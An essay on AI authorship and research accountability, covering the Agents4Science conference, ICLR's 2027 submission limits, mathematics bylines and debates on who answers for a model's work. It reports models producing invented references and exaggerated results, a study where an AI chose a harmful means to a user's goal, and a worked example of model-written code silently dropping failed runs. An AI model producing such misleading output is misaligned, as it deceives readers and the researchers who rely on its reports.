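Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required papers to list an AI system as first author, although ordinary venues forbid listing one as an author at all. People could be co-authors. The organisers explain in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* that existing norms encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI contributed. AI agents had to do most of the research and writing, so the conference excluded papers that depended heavily on laboratory work by their human authors.

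*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, and the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went on to a human expert. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

All 48 accepted papers had a model as first author, and 27% credited more than one model. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 62.5% of the papers, and Claude and Gemini each appeared in a third. Only 16.7% used a specialised research agent. Most teams used general-purpose commercial models, so a researcher didn't need a specialised system like The AI Scientist to take part.

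Each team had to complete a checklist about the AI system's share of the work. It asked separately about four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing and interpreting the results, and writing the paper. For each stage, authors chose one of four categories:

| Category | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
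| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

Unlike ICLR's 2027 task lists, the checklist records human involvement, which mattered to Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey respondents. For example, an author who accepted a model's hypothesis without reading it might choose D, while one who spent a month reworking it might choose B.

The completed checklists showed that people contributed more to the hypothesis and the design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This is awkward for disclosure rules that focus mainly on where ideas came from, because mistakes in an analysis are hard to see in the finished paper. The table gives the two overall figures that Bianchi and colleagues report.

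| Answers on the checklist | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues think the drop in the first row suggests that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The evidence for this is thin. The percentages for accepted papers correspond to 7 and 26 papers out of 47, so one checklist seems to be missing. If human involvement made no difference, about 11 of the 47 would have had D at every stage instead of 7, and a shortfall of that size would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. The second row hardly changes.

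Language models also did the first round of selection, and their scores differed widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.7 points. Gemini was the least reliable reviewer, yet its score could decide whether a paper advanced, because a paper it gave a 6 needed an average of only 3 from the other two models to reach the human reviewers.

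The authors filled in the checklist, and nobody checked their answers against logs. Authors at most conferences have a reason to understate what a model did, but these authors had a reason to overstate it because the conference wanted AI to lead. The categories are also hard to apply, for the same reason that Weaver and colleagues rejected a numerical threshold for disclosure. If a researcher suggests a topic in one sentence and then picks one of 50 hypotheses that a model offers, that choice might count as 5% of the work or as most of it.

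Even so, the checklist is useful for comparing stages within one paper. An author may not know whether AI did 60% or 80% of the analysis, but will usually know that it did more of the analysis than of the design. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. It would work better if authors also wrote a sentence about what people did at each stage, because that is easier to check than a percentage.

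Authors could also describe the models' limitations, and they complained of invented references, exaggerated results and faulty code. Several found the models' ideas unoriginal. The organisers' software found no suspicious references in 111 of the 253 papers, or 44%. The other 56% had at least one reference that the software could not match to anything online. Some of those references were probably real but obscure, and nobody seems to have confirmed them by hand, whereas ICLR and GPTZero did confirm theirs. But many authors submitted lists with apparent errors even though they knew that the conference was checking references and would publish all the papers and reviews.

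Authors could also submit the same work to other conferences and journals, but an ordinary venue would require them to remove the model listed as first author. The study would then have two official records, only one of which would credit a model with leading it.

### Human authors and submission limits at ICLR

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required a human author even when a model had produced an "entire piece of research". The rule still allowed a fully automated paper if a person was named as its author and, under the conference's general policy, disclosed the use of the model. It didn't limit how many such papers one person could put their name to. Requiring a human author does little to restrain the number of papers when finding ten publishable theorems costs about $2,000 in computation.

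ICLR's 2027 rules restrict the number instead. In its blog post on the new submission policies, ICLR explains that modern AI systems let people produce "paper-shaped objects" in fields they do not know, including papers whose main claims they can neither understand nor verify. Reviewing those papers takes experts, whose numbers grow much more slowly. The chairs set two limits:

- No author may appear on more than 20 submissions.
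- An author may submit at most one paper on which nobody is a qualified reciprocal reviewer, meaning an author with enough of a publication record at major AI conferences to review other people's submissions in return.

The chairs justify the second limit with figures from the year before. About 20% of the submissions to ICLR 2026, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Around 40% of these had authors who submitted several such papers. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of the group and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of the programme committee. A quarter of 3,900 is about 980, but ICLR's earlier retrospective gives only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. The chairs rounded their percentages and may have counted some papers differently.

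Newcomers would be expected to do worse than established researchers, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that AI wrote the papers. The chairs say that many of these papers clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, though they give no number, and that many others were excellent. They expect the share of submissions without a qualified reviewer to be much higher for 2027, based on what other conferences have told them.

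Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers for the 2026 conference, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers and think they could have defended a much lower limit. They didn't set one because a stricter limit at short notice might have hurt junior researchers, who often can't control how many papers the head of their laboratory expects to sign. The limit is also meant to stop any one established researcher from lending their name to newcomers' papers on a very large scale.

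The chairs admit that the rule has drawbacks, including gift authorship, in which someone is named as an author without having contributed. A newcomer with five papers now has a reason to find an established researcher who will accept it on four of them. ICLR is looking for gift authorships and asks people to report them, but they are hard to prove, and they make it harder to know who did the research. The rule may also hurt honest newcomers. The chairs mention established researchers from other fields, whose publications don't qualify them to review, and junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit after earlier conferences reviewed them badly.

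These limits apply regardless of how authors made their papers. A doctoral student with no qualified co-author who spent two years on two careful studies, without AI, may submit only one of them, the same as someone who generated 50 papers in a weekend. That is unfair to the student, but it lets ICLR keep out the other 49 without relying on an AI detector or a disclosure statement. It also reduces the load on reviewers before review begins, which a penalty for invented references cannot do. The chairs decided that these drawbacks were smaller than the burden on everyone without the limits. They plan to share data on the results, which should show whether newcomers' papers suddenly had more well-known co-authors.

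### Bylines in mathematics

Mathematicians have had to decide whose name goes on a result when an AI system found the whole proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists among the values of mathematics that specific authors take credit for a result and are responsible for its correctness. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the declaration's recommendations for individual researchers, including to "affirm the humanity of authorship". According to The Next Web, the declaration asks mathematicians not to list AI systems as authors.

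In May 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The paper's only author is "OpenAI". According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected to naming only the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had made the proof possible. The post compares this with the physicists who confirmed the Higgs boson, who signed as the "ATLAS Collaboration" but listed nearly 3,000 names at the end of their paper. According to the post, OpenAI should do the same if it publishes its paper.

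OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in its ten August results but argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they were produced. Some journals could not accept that arrangement. ACM's criteria, as quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, require each author to be "an identifiable human being" and do not permit collective authorship.

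Being responsible for a paper's correctness also doesn't cover giving credit for the ideas in it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in one of the August results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company's first press release did not seem to acknowledge. Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it credits the people whose ideas it uses.

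Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had listed Claude as an author (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*). In February 2026, as a compromise, four theoretical physicists added an OpenAI employee to their author list "on behalf of" the ChatGPT model they had used extensively, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett (*What does generative AI mean for science?*). This gives readers a person to contact, but that person may not be able to explain the physics.

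People's main contribution to these papers may now be explaining the results, whoever is listed as author. Anthropic's two mathematicians studied Claude's proof about the Riemann zeros and wrote a shorter note for experts. In August, one of them, Levent Alpöge, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which would settle a long-standing question in geometry. He attached a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes another mathematician, Abouzaid, calling it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. ICLR's 2027 rules would only recommend disclosing that a model had drafted such a paper, although the drafting here delayed the experts trying to verify the result.

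## Who is responsible for work a model did

Most conferences and journals hold the human authors responsible for everything in a paper, including whatever a model did. This rule tells editors whom to contact when a result turns out to be false. It doesn't explain why authors should answer for a proof they can't follow or a script they never opened, or how much blame they deserve if the proof or script is wrong.

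### Why authors answer for everything

In the winter of 2022–23, a few researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and journals had to decide whether to allow it. *Nature* refused, but let researchers use the tools if they disclosed it. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, also rejected AI authors and argued that researchers should not use AI in preparing manuscripts at all. Resnik and Hosseini's *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (2025) contrasts his view with that of Jenkins and Lin, who would have accepted an AI system as an author if it contributed enough. Most publishers took a position between these two. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) ruled out AI authors but allowed disclosed use. COPE ruled them out because AI tools "cannot take responsibility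 for the submitted work". *Science* later dropped its ban on using the tools.

AI research agents can now do most of a study, so Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, asked whether the ban still makes sense. They think it does, for these reasons:

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work and to consent to its publication.
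2. Only a moral agent can do either. A moral agent understands its duties and has its own motivation to act on them.
3. Current AI systems are not moral agents.
4. Somebody must answer for published research.
5. So AI systems can't be authors, and the people who use them must answer for what they produce.

The argument depends on the difference between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but doesn't deserve blame. The parent may deserve blame for failing in a duty to supervise the child.

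Resnik and colleagues give human authors three duties. Authors must oversee the agent closely, treating it like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They must disclose its name, version and contribution. After publication, they must remain accountable by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to any allegation of misconduct. *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, likewise makes human authors "solely accountable" for all content, including code that a model wrote.

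The third step is the most contentious. Resnik and colleagues doubt that current systems have moral understanding because there is too little evidence of consciousness, self-awareness or emotions such as guilt, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think moral understanding requires less. The ban could be justified without settling this dispute, because a company may withdraw a model a year after the paper appears, and nobody could then question it.

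Authorship is harder to assign when the agent did nearly everything. If the only person involved just skimmed the draft, nobody qualifies as an author, because the model can't take responsibility and the person hasn't contributed enough. Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, somebody might still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. Those tasks are worth doing, but it is odd to assign them mainly so that a paper can have an author.

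The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the claim that authors must take responsibility for their work. He argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024) that scientists routinely sign papers they could not answer for. The ICMJE requires every author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. But in a medical trial run at many sites, a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and nobody may be able to confirm that every site collected its data properly. If authors have to answer for the whole paper, many of these people aren't authors either.

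Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a requirement for authorship, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it and move many scientists into a lesser category. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI. Resnik and colleagues reply that somebody must be responsible when data can't be reproduced or images look fabricated. That is a good reason to keep accountability, but it doesn't show that every author has to answer for the whole paper.

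### The Verona Declaration and epistemic control

A student could sign a form accepting responsibility for a machine-made proof without understanding any of it. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026), published on 10 November, is meant to prevent this. It requires researchers to keep "epistemic control", meaning the understanding and judgement they need to direct and critically assess their own research.

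The declaration's reasoning is that people can trust science because accountable researchers can justify its claims. Researchers who don't understand the work can't justify it, whatever they have signed. Delegating a scientific task to generative AI is therefore legitimate "only where researchers can exercise meaningful responsibility". The declaration isn't binding and doesn't forbid any particular use.

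On this view, the same delegation can be right for one person and wrong for another. The Anthropic employee who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis could not have judged the result alone, but the group could, because it included two of the company's mathematicians. The declaration also makes developing the ability to judge results a goal of research education, which suggests that students should learn to check a kind of work before they delegate it.

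Researchers should disclose their use of AI "in proportion to its influence on scientific claims". If a system forms part of the evidence for a claim, they should report it as a research instrument. By this standard, ten lines of scoring code that determine the main result need a fuller account than twenty pages of polished prose. The standard would close the gap in conference rules that only recommend disclosing help with code. But authors have to judge the influence themselves, and an author who hasn't noticed that a script drops data will underestimate the script's influence.

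Long proofs are a difficult test for the declaration. Reading a million-line proof at ten seconds a line would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If a computer has checked the proof in Lean, the researcher doesn't have to read it all, but still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the paper claims. Together, these checks can give better grounds for believing the theorem than most human refereeing, but the researcher may still have no idea why the theorem is true.

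The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that proofs provide both certainty and an understanding of why a result holds. It accepts extremely long proofs, provided that understanding them doesn't in principle require proprietary knowledge or equipment. So length alone doesn't put a proof beyond epistemic control. A researcher who has checked only the statement can responsibly claim that the theorem is true, but should not claim to be able to explain it.

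A large codebase is harder to control than a Lean proof because no program can certify that an experiment measures what the paper says it does. Requiring researchers to read every line isn't realistic, since most AI papers already depend on software libraries that nobody on the team has read. But those libraries have thousands of other users who find and report faults, while code that a model generated last week may have only one user. A researcher can still read the parts that split the data, exclude runs and calculate scores, and test them on small examples with known answers. Someone who couldn't do that even with plenty of time doesn't have epistemic control.

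Levy's examples are a problem for the Verona Declaration too. They include scientific models whose development nobody can now reconstruct, so nobody can fully answer for research that uses them. The declaration's standard would exclude some accepted science if applied strictly, but a loose reading would let almost anyone claim to exercise "meaningful" responsibility. Nihar Shah's interviews with authors whose papers faced rejection suggest one way to apply it, since people who can't explain their own notation or results don't have control of the work. An interview is less helpful when authors understand the method well but have never looked at the code.

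### Sharing responsibility, and the responsibility gap

If people should answer for what they control, authors share responsibility with others. A supervisor may tell a student to use an agent and allow two days for the experiment. The university decides which tools to provide and whether to train people to use them, the conference decides whether to ask for logs, and the company behind the model decides how much of the model's work users can see.

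Shared responsibility appears in law and policy, though few people defend it as a complete theory. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, notes that the US definition of recklessness may make both researchers and their supervisors more accountable. The European Commission's October guidelines make separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders. The Verona Declaration describes several risks of generative AI as structural, meaning that individual diligence can't remove them. It also gives computing researchers a special duty to design systems whose work others can scrutinise and reproduce, because they build AI systems as well as use them.

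Resnik and colleagues hold the author responsible but suggest a way to trace faults to the tool. Each research agent would have an identifier, like the serial number on an electron microscope, and researchers could use it to connect similar errors in different papers. Agents are updated, however, so somebody would have to decide when an update requires a new identifier.

Autonomous agents may also create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for what the agent did. People deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen or controlled. An agent may do something its user could neither foresee nor control, and the agent doesn't deserve blame either because it isn't a moral agent.

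Resnik and colleagues consider it "morally indefensible" for nobody to be responsible when an AI agent does something that would be misconduct if a person did it, so they hold the human scientist responsible. They admit this may seem harsh, because research leaders are not usually fully responsible for their students' misdeeds, but an agent, unlike a student, can't take the blame.

But needing somebody to blame doesn't make a particular person blameworthy. A better answer to the gap is that users control whether to delegate the work and whether to publish it unchecked. Anyone who knows that an agent is unpredictable and publishes its output anyway has taken that risk. The remaining gap is much smaller and covers cases such as a company silently changing a model after a researcher has tested it carefully.

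Ordinary people don't always blame the user most. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a case in which a user set an innocuous goal and an AI system chose a harmful way to reach it, causing financial losses. They gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. They also thought the system was better able to foresee the outcome. The study is a reason not to assume that the public will find it obvious that users are fully responsible. It is less relevant to papers, because an author can check the work before publishing it.

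The main danger in sharing responsibility is that everyone leaves the checking to somebody else. Suppose three co-authors would each notice a fault half the time if they looked. If they all check independently, they will all miss it one time in eight, but if each relies on the other two to check, they will always miss it. Levy's proposal that authors answer only for their own contributions has a similar weakness, because the model's contribution belongs to none of them. A team could fix this by naming one person to check and answer for each substantial piece of work a model did.

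*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that people, models, data and platforms may all take part in creating a work, but that authorship still requires a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. This requirement is compatible with asking universities to provide training and companies to provide better logs.

### Full blame and partial credit

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that authors who must accept all the blame for a model's mistakes shouldn't expect all the credit for its successes. People can deserve blame just for being reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit they must have shown effort or talent, or made some sacrifice. A model reduces the effort and skill a task requires but not the duty to be careful, so its users face the same standard for blame as before and a higher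 one for credit.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether the public agrees, in a 2023 experiment with 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin used a standard language model, a model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing, or no model. The post turned out to contain either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of no model. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison.

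| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Down 18.5 points | Up 11.4 points |
| United States | Down 24.7 points | Up 5.5 points, not significant |
| China | Down 11.8 points | Down 3.1 points, not significant |

This is roughly what the theory predicts, and the British participants' responses went beyond the prediction. Robin also received more blame than credit when no model was involved, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference. Earp and colleagues also caution against comparing the blame and credit scales directly.

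Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment is also about careless use and doesn't show how much credit people would give a researcher who had spent a month testing a model's hypothesis. Scientists also reward things other than effort. Someone who makes an important discovery by accident gets credit for recognising it, and nobody thinks less of a statistician for using software instead of long division. A researcher who chooses a good problem, rejects 20 bad answers from a model and checks the remaining one has done skilled work, and may deserve as much credit as one who worked without a model, but for different work.

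Authorship combines credit with accountability, and a model can't accept accountability, so it shouldn't be named as an author even if a paper's human authors deserve less than full credit. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), Schuklenk, a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics*, writes that Earp and other colleagues may be right that generative AI will force journals to separate the functions that authorship combines. A paper could then describe what the model did in one place and name the people responsible for it in another. Disclosure statements can already do both, although few of the ICLR and EMNLP authors explicitly accepted responsibility in theirs.

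Resnik and colleagues would give the model no credit. They compare it to a car's fuel pump, which people repair or replace when it fails but don't praise when it works. They still want papers to list the system, so that readers can judge how far to trust the parts that depended on it. On this view, the credit that human authors lose doesn't have to go to anyone, though some of it may belong to other researchers. If a model's idea comes from two published papers, crediting the model would hide the researchers who most deserve the credit.

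The asymmetry also gives authors a reason not to mention that they used a model. If they disclose it, they may lose credit for a good result and still be blamed for a bad one, which *What Makes Creation Human?* describes as "losing on both sides". If authors also stated what they did themselves, such as choosing the problem or finding a flaw in the proof, readers would at least have something to credit them for.

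### The argument that responsible use may be impossible

All these arguments start from the assumption that researchers can use a model responsibly. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which mainly evaluates AI systems and their effects, doubts that they can. In its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity*, published in October 2026, the lab points to the technology's environmental harm, exploitation of workers, extraction of data, concentration of power and normalisation of surveillance. A researcher can't undo any of these problems by checking the output carefully. The lab concludes that these problems make responsible use "difficult, if not impossible".

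The lab also objects on scientific grounds that commercial models are opaque and keep changing, and that companies withdraw them. If researchers use a model to label data and its maker later retires the model, nobody can repeat the labelling to check whether it was sound.

The lab's default is not to use generative AI, and anyone who wants to use it has to justify the choice. Researchers should consider why they want it, what they might fail to learn by using it, and whether a colleague or another tool could help instead. The lab strongly questions its use for hypotheses and other ideas. It is more open to generated code if the researcher has set the design and if writing the code doesn't itself produce knowledge.

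*Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities, raises related objections. It opposes uncritical use of AI by students and staff and asks the universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. In its *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026), CoNRS Section 2, a French committee that evaluates researchers, accepts AI-assisted research and holds authors fully responsible for it. But it also asks what environmental, human and financial impact would be acceptable from researchers' collective use of these tools.

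The lab's position is hard to hold consistently. If these harms make responsible use impossible, no justification should be good enough, even for code. If a strong reason can outweigh the harms, responsible use is possible, and researchers have to weigh the harms against the benefits, as they do when they fly to a conference or run a large experiment. The statement is more convincing as a demand that researchers do this. Resnik and colleagues ask for something similar, but they don't start from a presumption against use.

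### A false result from unchecked code

In the earlier example, a model-written script silently left runs out of the average. Suppose the team trains its new method 20 times. The method reaches 80% accuracy in 15 runs, but in the other five, training collapses and the system guesses among ten answers, with 10% accuracy. The script drops those five runs, so the paper reports 80%, ahead of a rival method's 72%. The average over all 20 runs is 62.5%, which is below the rival's.

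How much blame the authors deserve depends on how careful they were and which standard applies. Under strict liability, people are responsible for an outcome however careful they were, but under a negligence standard they are responsible only if they took too little care.

| What the authors did | US misconduct rule | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and tested the script properly, but missed an obscure fault | Honest error | Not at fault | Liable |
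| Tested it on two successful runs and trusted it | Probably not misconduct | At fault | Liable |
| Never opened it, knowing that such scripts often drop data, and didn't care | Reckless | At fault | Liable |
| Noticed that five runs were missing and published anyway | Knowing | At fault | Liable |

A change in the wording of the US rule makes the verdict on two quick tests uncertain. In the draft, acting recklessly meant acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *Research Misconduct*. The final rule requires indifference to the risk. Authors who ran two quick tests may not have taken proper caution, but they were not indifferent. Universities also have discretion in determining honest error, according to COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, so two universities could reach different verdicts on the same team.

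In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue that anyone who uses a generative tool without checking its output for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism is reckless, because the risk is so well known. They add that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone. Resnik and colleagues want clearer guidance on how recklessness differs from negligence when an AI agent did the work.

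Their argument is most persuasive for invented references, which researchers have heard about for years. Researchers may know that generated code can contain bugs without knowing that it may leave out unfavourable data. The argument will also weaken as models improve. If one script in ten has a serious fault, a researcher who doesn't check looks indifferent, but if only one in 10,000 does, not checking may look reasonable. Fewer people would then check, and the rare fault would be more likely to be published.

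Strict liability avoids these questions about what authors knew, and it gives them a strong reason to test their code. It makes sense for corrections and retractions, since readers need to know that a result is false even if nobody was careless. It makes much less sense for bans and misconduct findings, because authors who expect the same punishment however careful they were have a reason to hide a mistake they discover. The Verona Declaration is closer to a negligence standard, because it treats misleading results as unacceptable whether they come from "negligence or intent".

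If authors answer for everything, this team must correct the paper in all four rows of the table. That settles who has to act but not how severe the consequences should be for anyone. Under the Verona Declaration, the team would be at fault earlier, when it relied on code that nobody had examined. A team whose unread script happened to produce a correct result would have made the same mistake by publishing it, but misconduct rules don't cover that team because its results are true.

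Sharing responsibility matters most when somebody prevented the authors from checking. A supervisor who demanded results overnight deserves some of the blame, and a conference that had asked for the run logs might have caught the fault. There is less reason to blame the model's maker unless the company concealed a known defect or promised that checking was unnecessary. By Porsdam Mann and colleagues' reasoning, the authors get full blame for the faulty script but would have earned little credit for a good one. Few researchers get much credit for writing a scoring script anyway, so they have little to gain from spending a day testing it.

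The script also reveals a problem with the AI Accountability Lab's more lenient treatment of code. The lab accepts generated code if the researcher has set the design. The team thought it had done so, but nobody had decided how to handle collapsed runs. The model's code therefore fixed part of the study's design, though it looked like routine programming.

### The same falsehood from copy-editing

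Now suppose the script works properly and the authors write, "In the 15 runs that did not collapse, accuracy averaged 80%." They ask a model to make the paper more concise. It returns, "Accuracy averaged 80%," and nobody notices the change. Readers get the same false impression as before, although the model only edited the prose.

This could still be falsification under the US misconduct rule, which makes no exception for omissions that happen during editing. The mistake was easier to catch than an obscure fault in a script, and so is harder to excuse, because the authors had the original sentence, understood it, and could have compared the two versions in a minute. It probably does less damage, though. If the paper's tables still include all 20 runs, an attentive reader can spot the contradiction, and the authors can correct one sentence without redoing the analysis.

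Disclosure rules that exempt copy-editing would miss this case, and a general note about AI editing wouldn't have told readers which qualification had disappeared. The note in *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* describes a better precaution. Its author told the model not to add claims, examples or citations, and accepted each change only after checking that the meaning was the same. The checking matters more than the instruction, because a model can change a claim just by deleting a few words.

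Comparing versions works less well if the edit introduces someone else's ideas. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) recounts a scenario from Earp and colleagues in which a researcher gives a model fragments of an argument and asks for "light edits". The resulting paragraph closely follows the substance and flow of an older work, "Smith (1975)", that the researcher has never read. The researcher could compare the paragraph with the fragments and see only improvements. Finding the debt to Smith would take a literature search, which few people would think to do after asking for light edits.
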